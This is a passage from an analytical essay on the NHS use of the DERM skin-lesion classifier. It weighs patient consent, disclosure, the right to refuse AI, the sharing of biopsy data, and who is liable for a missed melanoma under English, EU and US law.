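Ploug and Holm (2023), in *The right to a second opinion on Artificial Intelligence diagnosis*, concede that refusal protects patients poorly. Refusing avoids the software's errors but also loses its benefits, and does nothing to correct a wrong result. As the benefits grow, people may also start to consent out of habit. They therefore want patients to have a right to a second opinion as well, which the health service would have to arrange. They think another, independent AI system could provide it. Ploug and other colleagues have since also called for a right to an explanation, according to the Royal Society of Medicine's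 *AI in healthcare needs patient centred regulation to avoid discrimination*.

When AI only advises a dermatologist, a right to refuse it is usually easy to respect, because the dermatologist can leave the software off. If a patient refuses DERM, someone else has to read the photographs. If one in ten discharged patients asked a dermatologist for a second opinion, the reviews would occupy only about one full-time dermatologist across England. A second AI would be a poor substitute for now, because NICE has not recommended any other system for this job. Software trained on similar images could also easily miss the same melanomas, while a dermatologist could at least read the patient's history.

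### Information that would change a patient's choice

Some American scholars start from the law of informed consent, under which doctors must disclose anything material, meaning anything that would matter to a reasonable patient deciding whether to accept a service. Mello, Char and Xu point out in *Ethical Obligations to Inform Patients About Use of AI Tools* (2025) that doctors already use automatic heart-trace readers and online summaries of research without discussing them with patients. According to the Greenwall Foundation's *Navigating AI in Health Care*, the three scholars think that disclosing every tool would be impractical and could overwhelm patients and erode their trust.

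I. Glenn Cohen, a Harvard law professor, thinks American consent law does not usually require doctors to mention AI. He compares its advice to a doctor's other sources, including "vague memories from a medical school lecture" (quoted in Hatherley). But he thinks the answer could change if the AI plays an unusually large role in the decision, or if it is used to cut costs rather than to improve the patient's health. DERM makes the whole decision when it discharges someone, and the NHS uses it mainly to save dermatologists' time. On this view, patients should be told about it.

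The question is harder when the software advises a doctor. In the prospective study of Moleanalyzer pro, the software changed the outcome for about one harmless lesion in nine. If a dermatologist was going to remove a mole but now advises leaving it because the score was low, the score is part of the reason for the advice, and an honest explanation would include it. If the doctor and the software agreed, the patient would probably have made the same choice without knowing about the software.

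This test works only if the patient knows enough to raise a concern. *AI-Enhanced Healthcare* notes that patients who dislike AI may not ask about it because they may not realize a doctor is using it. It suggests that clinicians might always disclose AI to be safe. A dermatologist can do this in one sentence ("I also use a program that scores the mole, and I make the decision"), so the worry about overwhelming patients seems weak here. It is stronger in a hospital where dozens of programs schedule scans, check drug doses and sharpen images.

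### No special duty to mention it

Joshua Hatherley, a philosopher at the University of Copenhagen, argues that doctors do nothing wrong by using AI for advice without telling patients, since they aren't expected to disclose their own biases either. If a program is too risky to use without a warning, Hatherley thinks the hospital should fix it or stop using it, because asking patients to accept the risk shifts responsibility away from the hospital, the regulator and the maker.

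Hatherley also denies that patients' preferences can settle what counts as material. If many patients in a homophobic society would refuse treatment from a gay doctor, that would not oblige doctors to disclose their sexuality. People also tend to distrust algorithms even when these perform better. Hatherley calls this an irrational bias and argues that a reasonable patient would therefore not change their mind on hearing that a doctor had used one.

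The example is a good reason not to settle the question by survey. But a program's error rate, unlike a doctor's sexuality, is relevant to whether the diagnosis is right. It would also be hard to call a patient irrational for distrusting DERM, because the studies comparing recent versions with dermatologists included only 24 melanomas. There is even less evidence for patients with brown skin.

Hatherley's strongest point may be that disclosure can excuse bad practice, since a hospital might feel that it has done its duty once the patient has signed. Bioethics Today's *Disclosure as Absolution in Medicine* makes a similar complaint about the forms American clinics hand out on arrival, which patients rarely read and must accept to get any care. A respondent in *Developing professional ethical guidance for healthcare AI use (PEG-AI)*, a pilot survey, also worried that consent could shift responsibility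 from staff to patients. This risk is a reason to be strict about the quality of DERM as well as about consent, but a weak reason to keep patients uninformed.

None of this justifies discharging people by software without telling them. Hatherley considers only programs that support a clinician, and assumes the clinician makes the decision. The objection to a right of refusal likewise concerns a right to refuse any use of AI, not a right to refuse a diagnosis made entirely by software. Hatherley's longer work *Data over dialogue* (2025), however, defends a duty to disclose AI that recommends treatments, partly because such AI can interfere with patients' own decisions.

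When AI only advises the doctor, Hatherley is probably right that a doctor who forgets to mention it hasn't wronged the patient, so long as it made no difference to what the doctor recommended. If it did, the doctor should tell the patient, as they would about a blood test that changed the recommendation.

### What patients say they want to know

*Patient Perspectives on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Malignant Melanoma Diagnosis* (Lykke Lorentzen, Mikkelsen and colleagues, 2026) is a Danish interview study of ten people in a hospital screening programme, seven of whom had already had melanoma. They trusted AI but preferred it as support for a doctor, because two assessments made them feel "double-checked". They wanted doctors to be open about using it, particularly at first, and said knowing more about the evidence would increase their trust. If the doctor and the software disagreed,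 they wanted the lesion removed.

The interviewers also asked them to imagine finding a changed mole on a Friday. They could wait until the following week to see a doctor, or have staff who were not doctors take photographs that day, to be assessed by an AI that studies had shown to be better than a doctor. They liked the idea of a quick answer, even if the first result came from software. But the question assumed that the AI was better, which nobody has shown for DERM. The ten interviewees were also already under specialist care, and most patients on the urgent pathway have never had a skin cancer.

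In *Patients’ views on the use of artificial intelligence in healthcare*, a survey of patients in Aachen, Germany, about 81% wanted to know when AI was used in their diagnosis, and 10% did not want AI in any of the areas listed. While 87% favoured AI in diagnosis, only 17% favoured it for selecting patients. DERM does both, since its diagnosis decides who sees a specialist. A hospital that describes it only as a diagnostic aid would leave out the use that fewer patients favoured.

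Some patients don't mind whether they are told about the AI. In a study of prostate cancer care, *Patients’ and Physicians’ Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis*, one man said of his doctor, "It's his tool, he doesn't need to tell me." Another preferred to know, because the doctor's opinion would be partly the software's. Both were talking about a tool that a doctor uses. The first man didn't need to be told because he trusts his doctor, and that reason doesn't apply when no doctor has looked at the lesion.

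Professionals are divided too. Of 18 radiologists interviewed for *From resistance to reliance*, ten thought patients should know about AI and be able to consent, while five saw no need if a radiologist reviewed the result. In the focus groups for *Exploring the Ethical and Practical Considerations of Artificial Intelligence*, patient advocates and ethicists mostly favoured telling patients, but doctors feared overwhelming them. One participant asked whether surgeons would also need permission for each type of suture.

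*Radiology artificial intelligence for prioritized imaging and diagnosis of lung cancer* quotes a member of the public in Northern Ireland who thought that people should have a choice while AI is being tested, but not once it is proven. By that standard, clinicians need patients' consent to use DERM at least until NICE has assessed the evidence from its three years of conditional use. The case for consent might weaken afterwards, since few people expect to be asked before a machine counts their blood cells.

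### The law in late 2026

The leading UK case on what doctors must tell patients is *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board*, decided by the Supreme Court in 2015. Nadine Montgomery had diabetes and was expecting a large baby. Her obstetrician did not mention a 9 to 10% risk of the baby's shoulders getting stuck during the birth, and her son was born with severe disabilities. The court held that doctors must take reasonable care to tell patients about material risks and reasonable alternatives. A risk is material if a reasonable person in the patient's position would probably think it significant, or if the doctor knows, or should know, that this patient would.

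The chance that an all-clear from DERM is wrong is far below 9%, but the court refused to reduce materiality to percentages, and a missed melanoma can be fatal. A dermatologist reading the same photographs is an obvious alternative. A court could therefore easily decide that patients should be told that no doctor will look at them. However, *Montgomery* was about treatment, and it is less clear how it applies to the choice of who reads a photograph. *Ethical and legal considerations influencing human involvement*, which looks at AI in an NHS pathway, notes that doctors have traditionally decided how to run diagnostic tests, and that it is unclear whether patients can refuse to have AI analyse their tissue samples.

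Data protection law is more specific. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 relaxed the UK's rules on automated decisions but kept a stricter one for sensitive information such as health data. An organisation needs a person's explicit consent to use this data to make a significant decision about them without meaningful human involvement, except in narrow cases where there is a substantial public interest. Removing a patient from an urgent cancer pathway would very probably count as significant. The organisation must also tell people about such decisions and let them contest the result and get a human to intervene. Consent to autonomous discharge is therefore probably a legal requirement as well as good practice. A proper second read by a human would take the case outside this rule, but approving every case in seconds might not count as meaningful involvement.

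The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing. According to van Kolfschooten's *A health-conformant reading of the GDPR's right*, neither the AI Act nor the EU's traditional list of patients' rights includes a specific right against automated medical decisions. It is also unclear whether doctors must disclose their use of AI at every step.

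The AI Act fills only part of this gap. Since 2 August 2026 it has required that people know when they are interacting directly with an AI system, as *Artificial Intelligence in Gynecology and Obstetrics* explains. This covers a chatbot that answers questions about a mole, but probably not a program that reads a photograph in the background. The Act also requires that people be told when a high-risk system makes, or helps to make, a decision about them, but only for listed uses such as recruitment, credit scoring and emergency triage of patients. Medical devices count as high-risk under a different part of the Act, so being a medical device does not by itself bring a skin classifier under this duty. Italy has gone further with a 2025 law requiring that patients be told whenever AI is used in their care.

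*Leveraging law and ethics to promote safe and reliable AI/ML in healthcare* explains that some American states judge whether information is material by what a reasonable physician would disclose, and others by what a reasonable patient would want to know. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told Medical Economics' *Inside AI malpractice law* (2025) that consent law does not necessarily require doctors to disclose their use of AI in most cases, and that there have been few court rulings.

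Some states have passed their own laws. Texas requires practitioners who use AI for diagnosis to tell their patients and to review the records it creates. A second Texas law, in force since January 2026, requires health care providers to disclose AI by the time treatment starts, except in emergencies. A Texas doctor who uses DermaSensor would have to tell the patient. A California law in force since 2025 covers messages about a patient's health written by generative AI. These must carry a notice that AI wrote them and explain how to reach a human, unless a licensed professional has reviewed them. The law does not cover a classifier's label, but it would cover a result letter drafted by a language model and sent without that review. None of these laws gives patients a right to care without AI.

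### Consent in the NHS clinics

NHS England has written a template consent form and information leaflets that hospitals can adapt. Skin Analytics told NICE that it wrote its patient letters with the help of patients and relatives, including members of the support group MelaNoMore. But a clinician whose hospital was six months into a trial told NICE that, despite good leaflets, many patients "are not fully informed about the care pathway" when they arrive and need extra time to understand DERM and consent to it.

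NHS England also told NICE that at one hospital using DERM autonomously, 99.95% of patients had consented, or all but one in 2,000. This is hard to reconcile with the Aachen survey, in which one patient in ten didn't want AI at all. Patients worried about a mole may well want a quick answer more than people filling in a questionnaire do. However, some may sign without realising they have a choice, which would fit Ploug and Holm's worry about habitual consent. Patients have usually travelled to the clinic by the time staff ask, and refusing could seem to waste the journey.

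A better measure would be to ask a sample of patients, a week after discharge, who had read their photograph. If a third said a doctor had, the hospital would know its consent process was failing, whatever the forms showed.

The satisfaction surveys have a similar weakness. The evaluators from Surrey and Unity Insights found patients very happy with DERM, but pointed out to NICE that hospitals had generally told these patients that a dermatologist would review the images too. The surveys are therefore good evidence of how patients feel about DERM with a second read, but little evidence of how they feel when nobody checks the result.

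### What refusing costs the patient

NHS England says that patients who reject DERM can join a waiting list for teledermatology or a face-to-face appointment. Whether they are free to refuse depends on how long that list is. Several papers on AI in medicine, including *Preventive governance for patient‐centred medical AI*, argue that a right to refuse means little without a reasonable alternative. *Artificial Intelligence in Gynecology and Obstetrics* adds that refusing should not bring unjustified delay or worse care. *Patient Refusal of LLM-Assisted Care*, which is about chatbot-style models, argues that hospitals should accommodate refusals where feasible, but that patients have a weaker claim if this means running a parallel system.

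The parallel system already exists in the NHS. A hospital that uses DERM needs dermatologists to read photographs anyway, because DERM can't assess about a quarter of lesions and flags many of the rest. A patient who refuses DERM can be photographed at the same visit and join the queue for a dermatologist's reading. If one patient in ten refused, far more than do now, 19,500 of the 195,000 people whom DERM might otherwise discharge each year would need a ten-minute reading. That would take 3,250 hours, the work of about two dermatologists across England.

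Hospitals should also offer patients a fair choice, by comparing AI with teledermatology rather than with a long wait for a face-to-face appointment. Patients could then choose between having software read their photographs now and having a dermatologist read the same photographs in, say, ten days. Those who refuse AI could reasonably be asked to wait as long as anyone else whose photographs go to a dermatologist, but a wait of several months would make the right to refuse a formality.

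### What an adequate explanation would say

NICE says patients should have enough information about how AI compares with teledermatology and face-to-face assessment on waiting times and performance to decide whether to accept it. Some will need extra support to understand this information. A leaflet explaining this for autonomous use of AI might read as follows.

> A computer program called DERM will assess the photograph of your mole. If it finds nothing suspicious, no doctor will look at the picture, and you will leave the urgent cancer pathway. Of every 100 people with melanoma, the program wrongly clears at least three. Of every 500 people it clears, one or two have a melanoma or another skin cancer that can spread. Doctors miss cancers too, and nobody yet knows for certain whether they or the program miss more. The program does not check the rest of your skin or take into account whether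 the mole has bled or changed. If you get an all-clear, we ask you to keep a photograph of the mole and to call us on this number if it grows, bleeds or changes, even if our letter said it was harmless. You can ask for a dermatologist to read your photographs instead, today or after you get your result. The wait for that is currently 10 days.

These numbers are rough. The three in 100 is the company's monitoring figure, which is probably too low. For the one or two in 500, NICE's assessors' estimate implies two, and the newer company data imply about one if DERM clears half of the lesions. Each hospital should use its own waiting times. It should also use its own miss rate if it has enough cases, since Birmingham's results were noticeably worse than the average.

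Patients need both error rates. The rate of one or two in 500 is more useful to someone who has just had an all-clear, and the rate of three in 100 is more useful to someone who already strongly suspects a melanoma.

The explanation should also depend on skin colour. Patients with skin types 5 and 6 should hear that a clinician will review their result because there is little evidence on people with their skin type. Patients with type 4 skin may be discharged without a review, although the evidence is mostly from lighter skin, so they have the most to gain from knowing they can ask for a dermatologist.

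The result letter matters as much as the leaflet. DERM can identify the type of benign lesion, such as a seborrhoeic keratosis (a warty growth), but NHS England told NICE that many services had chosen not to use this option, so their patients learned only that the lesion was benign. Patients who know the type can look it up and notice if the description doesn't fit. NHS England said it would encourage hospitals to use the option.

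If every hospital used DERM, staff might have to explain it to about 430,000 patients a year. At three extra minutes each, that would take about 21,500 hours. Healthcare assistants and nurses, who are easier to recruit than dermatologists, would do most of this work, but hospitals would have to budget for it.

### Who else uses the photographs and biopsy results

Consenting to DERM reading a photograph is different from consenting to Skin Analytics keeping it. NICE lists the price of a DERM assessment as £30 per referral, or £38.20 if NHS teledermatology staff review the case. The £38.20 price falls to £35.90 if the hospital gives Skin Analytics the biopsy results of lesions that DERM has assessed, which saves £23,000 over 10,000 referrals.

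The company and everyone else need these biopsy results to find out when DERM is wrong, and nearly all the evidence on missed melanomas in routine use comes from them. The results can also help the company build a better product. The clinician who described poorly informed patients to NICE believed that Skin Analytics was using NHS pathology reports to train its software, and asked whether the NHS had "under sold" them. The company's latest monitoring data cover 116,419 lesions, from perhaps 98,000 patients. If every hospital had taken the discount, the NHS would have saved about £225,000 over two years in return for the results. That seems a low price for data that help show regulators and other customers how well the product works, although the NHS also gets the safety monitoring.

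The British Association of Dermatologists told NICE about work on an NHS-owned image collection that any company could use to test its software. This would leave the NHS in control of the data and make products easier to compare.

All ten patients in the Danish study were happy for their images to train future AI, and one said that it "doesn't do me any harm". But they were asked about training a hospital's photo machine on its own pictures, with no mention of a company or a discount. Lykke Lorentzen and colleagues note that Danes are known for trusting their authorities. British patients may be just as willing, but somebody should ask them a question that mentions the company and the discount.

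It would make sense to treat safety monitoring and training separately. Hospitals should explain safety monitoring to patients but should not make it optional, because the miss rate would be unreliable if some patients with missed cancers had opted out. The form should have a separate box for training new versions of the product, and patients who leave it blank should still get DERM on the same terms. The form should also mention the discount hospitals get for sharing results, since it gives them a reason not to draw attention to the choice.

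## Who answers for a missed melanoma?

In England, a patient sent home with an undiagnosed melanoma would normally claim against the hospital, whether a dermatologist accepted the software's "benign" result or DERM made the decision alone. The patient might get nothing, because hospitals pay compensation only for negligence, and a doctor or a program can miss a melanoma without anyone being negligent. Someone may still be to blame if no court awards damages, and the hospital owes the patient an explanation even if nobody was at fault.

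Suppose a woman has a melanoma 0.7 mm thick on her calf, and the software classifies it as benign. A year later it is 1.7 mm thick and has reached a lymph node. Surgery at the first visit would almost certainly have cured her. Now she needs more extensive surgery and probably drugs, and about a quarter of people at her stage die within five years.

This could happen in two ways. A dermatologist might find the mole hard to judge, see a low score from an advisory program and send her home. Or a healthcare assistant might photograph it, DERM might label it benign, and she might get a letter without any doctor having looked at the mole.

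### Whether anyone is to blame

People usually blame someone for what a machine does only if that person could have predicted and controlled it. In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that this condition fails for machines that learn. Engineers who train a neural network don't write its rules, so they can't say how it will classify a new photograph, and the hospital using it knows even less. Neither can fairly be blamed for a mistake they couldn't have predicted. Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines or accept a "responsibility gap", in which they do harm that nobody is responsible for.

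This fits DERM's discharge of the woman quite well. Nobody at Skin Analytics could have predicted that DERM would clear her mole, and nobody at the hospital looked at it. It fits the dermatologist's case less well, because the dermatologist examined the mole and could have removed it.

But the company and the hospital did know that DERM misses at least three in every 100 melanomas, so they could be sure it would miss someone's, even if they couldn't know it would miss hers. The company chose the threshold, and the hospital chose to stop second reads. Both are responsible for those choices, even if the choices were reasonable. Matthias's argument is also strongest for machines that keep learning in use, but DERM's algorithm is fixed.

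The philosopher Daniel Tigard denies that Matthias's gap exists, because people can hold each other to account without proving that anyone controlled the outcome. John Danaher thinks some gaps are welcome, because a machine can spare people the suffering of making tragic choices. Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens, writing about autonomous weapons, suggest that someone in authority could agree beforehand to answer for whatever the machine does.

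Their suggestion seems the most useful for a hospital. A medical director could sign for DERM's discharges and agree to meet any patient DERM harmed. The signature would mean little if the director couldn't change anything, so the role should include the power to bring back second reads.

### The case for holding the clinician responsible

A dermatologist who accepts a low score from the software has still made the decision. They had the patient in front of them and could ask whether the mole had bled. If they could pass the blame to the software, they would have less reason to look carefully.

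In *Legal and ethical considerations of artificial intelligence in skin cancer diagnosis*, Jobson, Mar and Freckelton explain how this works in Australian law, which has much in common with English law. The clinician owes the patient a duty of care, and may be negligent if their check on the software is not rigorous and tailored to the patient. They give the example of a patient who is unlikely to return for follow-up and may be better off having the lesion removed, even if the software suggests only watching it.

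Jobson and colleagues also quote the objection that making clinicians fully liable "disconnects accountability from the locus of control". They call this problem a "moral crumple zone", because the clinician absorbs the blame and protects the system, as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash and protects the people inside. Tom Lawton, an intensive care doctor in Bradford, and colleagues made a similar argument in 2024, warning that clinicians could become "liability sinks". The software reduces their job to a quick check of its advice, but they remain answerable for the outcome even though they can't see how it reached that advice.

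How unfair it is to blame the clinician depends on whether they could have caught the error. Second readers seem to find about three in five of the cancers that DERM wrongly clears, so blaming a reviewer for a miss would often be unjust. A dermatologist who sees the patient in person has more information and can fairly be expected to do better.

In an NHS hospital, the employer pays the damages, so a dermatologist bears the blame more than the financial loss. They may face a complaint or an investigation by the General Medical Council (which licenses doctors), and may feel a lot of guilt. Doctors in private practice depend on their own insurance or indemnity cover.

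American doctors are usually more exposed to liability, and in November 2026 the American Medical Association (AMA) called for federal and state laws to protect them when an AI product harms a patient despite being used as intended, according to *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026). The AMA is worried about cases in which a doctor can't check the program's inputs, such as when it makes a plausible recommendation based on incomplete laboratory results.

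Such protection is compatible with the oversight the American Medical Association asked of physicians in June, if doctors answer for that oversight and makers answer for faults it could not have found. But protection in every case of intended use would also cover the dermatologist who barely glanced at the woman's calf.

### The case for holding the hospital responsible

The woman was the hospital's patient, and she probably couldn't name the company that made the software. The hospital chose the software, trained the people taking the photographs, wrote the letter and decided whether anyone would check the result. The hospital is also easy to find and can pay.

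Some failures are clearly within its control. A routine audit in Birmingham and West Suffolk found that staff had taken a small number of photographs with an unapproved type of dermoscopic lens, according to *Real-world post-deployment performance of a novel machine learning-based digital health technology*. If the woman's photograph had been one of these, the fault would have been in how it was taken rather than in the network.

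The objection is that a hospital can't inspect the network or retrain it. If the software is at fault, taxpayers would cover the company's mistake unless the contract let the hospital recover the money. Contracts can also do the reverse, through indemnification clauses that make the hospital cover the company's losses. *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* (Bruce, 2026) reports that the AMA's October 2026 framework divides responsibility among physicians, developers and health systems, and criticises vendors' use of these clauses. Under the November policy, hospitals and other organisations that require doctors to use a particular AI product should answer for the harm its errors cause.

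For DERM, the right starting point seems to be to give the patient one organisation to claim from. The hospital and the company can argue afterwards about how to divide the cost.

### The case for holding the maker responsible

Only the maker can change the software. It also sees results from every hospital, so it can spot a problem that looks like bad luck at any one of them. It profits from sales, and it would have a stronger reason to prevent missed melanomas if it had to pay for them.

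Digital Diagnostics, an American company that makes an autonomous diagnostic system, has accepted this. Its software, LumineticsCore, checks photographs of the retina for damage caused by diabetes. Regulators authorised it in 2018, under the name IDx-DR, for use in primary care. Staff photograph the eyes, and the software recommends either a visit to an eye specialist or another test in 12 months. No specialist reviews the photographs. The company's founder, the ophthalmologist Michael Abramoff, has argued that the maker of an autonomous system should be liable for its diagnostic errors when clinics use it as intended, and the company carries malpractice insurance. The AMA has taken the same view of autonomous systems since 2019.

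The same reasoning applies to DERM. Neither a family doctor who can't read retinal photographs nor a healthcare assistant with a dermoscopic lens can fairly be blamed for a wrong reading. The cost of accepting liability would be different, though. In the trial that led to its approval, the eye system caught 87.2% of the patients it should have flagged, while DERM catches a much higher share of melanomas. But diabetic eye disease usually develops slowly, and a patient whose disease the system misses should have another test a year later. A melanoma can kill, and DERM's patients have no second appointment at which a missed one could be caught.

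A promise like this also covers only mistakes in reading the photograph, and only if staff used the product as its label allows. It wouldn't help a patient whose result letter went to an old address. Skin Analytics' insurance pays only for what the company is legally liable for, so it doesn't settle the extent of that liability.

Maker liability could also increase false alarms. A company that pays for every miss and nothing for a false alarm does best by flagging almost every mole. Hospitals would stop buying a product that did this, which limits the problem, but they might not notice a gradual rise in false alarms. A contract that makes the maker liable for misses should therefore set a minimum specificity.

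### The case for a no-fault fund

Søren Holm, Catherine Stanton and Benjamin Bartlett argued in 2021 that AI strengthens the case for compensating patients without requiring proof of fault. With a doctor, a hospital and a software company involved, a patient could spend years trying to find out whose mistake it was, and might learn that nobody was negligent.

New Zealand already does this for medical injuries in general. Its public accident scheme pays patients injured by treatment, including some whose doctors failed to diagnose them, and in return they generally can't sue for compensation. Sweden has a patient insurance scheme, where the test for a missed diagnosis is broadly whether an experienced specialist would have recognised the signs.

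Sweden's test would suit DERM well. A fund could pay if an experienced dermatologist, shown the same photographs and history, would have kept the patient on the urgent pathway. It can't sensibly pay for every cancer found after an all-clear, because some were invisible or had not yet developed. The woman would not need to prove anything about the network, and the company would not have to pay for melanomas that nobody could have recognised.

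The fund need not be prohibitively expensive. If hospitals across England used DERM, it might clear about 195,000 people a year. If one in 500 of them had a melanoma or squamous cell carcinoma, that would be about 390 people. Suppose one in 20 of those cases led to serious harm and an average payment of £200,000. Both figures are guesses, but on them the fund would pay out about £4 million a year. That is about £8 for each of the roughly 490,000 patients DERM can assess, compared with the £30 per referral that DERM currently costs.

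A fund has two weaknesses. If every maker paid the same levy, a careless one would pay no more than a careful one, so the levy should rise with a product's miss rate. It would also be odd if patients had to prove negligence to be compensated when a dermatologist missed their melanoma, but not when DERM did. A fair scheme would cover both, but that would mean reforming medical compensation in general, which is much harder than adding a levy to one product.

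### English negligence law

A patient claiming negligence must show that the hospital owed her a duty of care, that its care fell below the required standard, and that this caused her harm. Under the *Bolam* case of 1957, a doctor meets the standard by acting as a responsible body of doctors would. Since the *Bolitho* case of 1997, that practice must also stand up to logical scrutiny.

If a dermatologist discharged the woman, the court would ask whether a responsible dermatologist could have done the same. The hospital would probably win if her mole looked ordinary. If it looked worrying, the low score would be a poor defence, because the program is only meant to inform the doctor's judgement.

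If DERM discharged her, there is no doctor's judgement to test. She could argue that the hospital was careless in how it used DERM, for instance by photographing a lesion it should have excluded. But a hospital that followed NICE's conditions could say that responsible clinicians support what it did. She might then lose even if almost any dermatologist would have removed the mole. A court could avoid this by holding the hospital to the standard of a dermatologist reading the same photographs. That would be fairer, since without DERM a dermatologist would have read them, but it isn't clear that English courts would do it.

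She would also have to prove that the delay caused her harm. *Gregg v Scott*, decided by the House of Lords in 2005, shows how hard this can be. A doctor wrongly told Malcolm Gregg that a lump under his arm was benign. It was a lymphoma, and a nine-month delay cut his chance of surviving ten years without the disease from 42% to 25%. He lost his claim by three votes to two. Since his chance had been below 50% from the start, he could not show that prompt treatment would probably have cured him, and the court would not compensate him for a reduced chance.

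The woman with the 0.7 mm melanoma has a stronger case, because prompt surgery would very probably have cured her. But she would have to show that the tumour was still thin at the first visit, when nobody measured it. DERM's stored photograph would help an expert estimate its thickness then, and she might have no such evidence if a dermatologist had only looked at the mole. A patient whose melanoma was already advanced when DERM cleared it might lose for the same reason as Gregg.

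She could also sue the maker under the Consumer Protection Act 1987, which makes producers liable for defective products without proof of carelessness. The Act was written when most products were physical objects, and it is unsettled whether software supplied over the internet counts as a product. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, began reviewing the Act in 2025.

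### American and European law

American malpractice law varies by state, but its basic elements are the same. Juries usually decide whether a doctor met the standard of care after hearing experts hired by each side. Medical Economics' *The new malpractice frontier* (2025) suggests that the standard may come to include AI. A doctor could then be negligent for failing to use a good program, as well as for relying on a bad one.

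A federal anti-discrimination rule may also matter to patients with dark skin. According to the AMA, the final rule requires physicians to make "reasonable efforts" to identify and reduce discriminatory harms from algorithms.

The US Supreme Court held in *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008) that federal premarket approval, the strictest route to market for a medical device, blocks many state-law claims against the device's maker. DermaSensor reached the market by a less demanding route, so its maker may not have this protection.

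The European Union has just made claims against makers easier. Its new Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to put it into national law. Older products stay under the 1985 rules. The main changes for a patient are these:

- Software counts as a product, including AI and software that runs on the maker's servers.
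- A court can order the maker to disclose relevant evidence, and can presume that the product was defective if the maker refuses.
- If technical complexity makes the case excessively difficult to prove, the court can presume a defect or a causal link that the patient has shown to be likely.
- The maker stays liable for defects that arise from its own later updates, or from its failure to supply safety updates.
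- Patients whose injuries are slow to appear have up to 25 years to claim, instead of ten.

The patient's claim still requires a defective product, and one missed melanoma may not prove a defect. A maker could point out that the software had met its stated miss rate of 3%. A patient would have a better case if the software did much worse than stated on her type of skin, or if an update had made it worse. The new rules therefore help patients more when a classifier is bad than when a good one makes an occasional mistake.

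The European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 to help people sue for negligence. It would have let courts presume, in some cases, that a defendant's fault had caused the AI's harmful output. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement. Negligence claims over AI therefore still depend on national law, including claims against hospitals, which the Product Liability Directive does not usually cover.

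### A heart test that came back normal

An Alabama case shows how these arguments can arise in court. Joshua Sampson was 29 when he went to a clinic for heart tests in 2015, a few months after his father died of a heart defect. Staff sent his measurements to a company called HeartWise, whose software reported each result as normal or abnormal. According to the ruling in *Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems Corporation, et al*, published on Justia, the report put his heart ultrasound in the normal range. One of the clinic's doctors testified that nobody had interpreted the ultrasound images before Sampson died. His mother said a nurse practitioner had told him, in effect, that he was healthy. Sampson died of an inherited heart condition less than three weeks after that appointment.

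His widow sued HeartWise, the clinic and its two doctors. In 2023 the Alabama Supreme Court upheld the dismissal of the negligence claim against HeartWise, for several reasons, but revived the fraud claim because there was substantial evidence that Sampson had relied on what the company said about its program. The company's brochure claimed to eliminate "months of experimentation finding the right diagnosis". The court also revived the negligence claims against the clinic and the doctors, on procedural grounds. Bettelheim reports only that the developer was not held liable because its licence left the final medical decisions to doctors. The court decided which claims could continue and did not rule on who was at fault.

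HeartWise's software followed fixed medical rules rather than learning from data, so the case is only a partial guide to AI. But a contract saying that doctors make the decisions did not protect the company from claims based on its advertising. NHS patients rarely choose the software that assesses them, so few could make the same argument about DERM. A hospital that had relied on a maker's statements about accuracy might be able to.

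Experts told Bettelheim (2026) that courts have set few precedents on diagnostic AI in fields such as radiology (*Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy*). A Florida man has sued OpenAI, claiming that ChatGPT's advice delayed his treatment for a blood clot in the lung, but his case concerns a consumer chatbot (The News International, 2026, *OpenAI sued after ChatGPT's health advice led to medical emergency, lawsuit claims*).

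### What mock jurors think of doctors who follow AI

Because there are so few rulings, researchers have asked members of the public to judge invented cases. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) described a cancer patient to about 2,000 American adults. An AI program recommended either the standard dose of a chemotherapy drug or a dose five times as high. The doctor accepted or rejected the advice, and the patient was harmed in every version. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable doctor could have made that decision.

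Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2023 and 2024 with American adults, German adults and German doctors (*How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, 2026). The table gives the average ratings, where a higher number means a more reasonable decision. For German doctors who accepted unusual advice, the paper prints 60.07, evidently a misprint for 6.07.

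| | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German adults | German doctors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted standard advice | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Accepted unusual advice | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Rejected unusual advice | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| Rejected standard advice | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

Every group gave its lowest rating to doctors who rejected standard advice and, in most cases, its highest to those who accepted it. In the newer study, doctors received about the same rating whether they accepted or rejected unusual advice. Among Americans, the penalty for rejecting standard advice fell from 1.9 points to 0.7, though small changes in the wording may explain some of the drop.

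In a related experiment on missed diagnoses rather than treatment, Michael Bernstein of Brown University and colleagues gave mock jurors cases in which a radiologist overlooked a brain bleed or a lung cancer. The figures below are the percentages of jurors who sided with the patient, as reported by 2 Minute Medicine (2025).

| | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 56.3% | 63.5% |
| AI also missed it | 50.0% | 65.2% |
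| AI also missed it, and jurors learned how often its all-clears are wrong | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| AI found it, and the radiologist disagreed | 72.9% | 78.7% |

A dermatologist who accepts an AI's wrong "benign" result is in the same position as a radiologist whose AI also missed the problem. Jurors treated that radiologist about the same as one who had no AI, so the software's agreement gave little protection by itself. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) quotes Bernstein as saying that jurors became "more radiologist friendly" when they learned the AI's error rates.

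In a melanoma case, each side would cite a different accuracy figure. The defence could say that 99.9% of DERM's all-clears for melanoma are right, so trusting one was reasonable. The patient's lawyer could say that DERM misses at least one melanoma in 32, so the doctor should have been more careful. Both figures come from the company's own results.

Doctors face the greatest legal danger when they overrule a program that turns out to be right. A dermatologist who discharges a patient whose mole DERM has labelled melanoma takes that risk, although most lesions that DERM flags are harmless. If fear of a lawsuit leads dermatologists to biopsy more of these lesions, false alarms will cost more and DERM will save less time. Bernstein also expects more of this "defensive medicine" in radiology.

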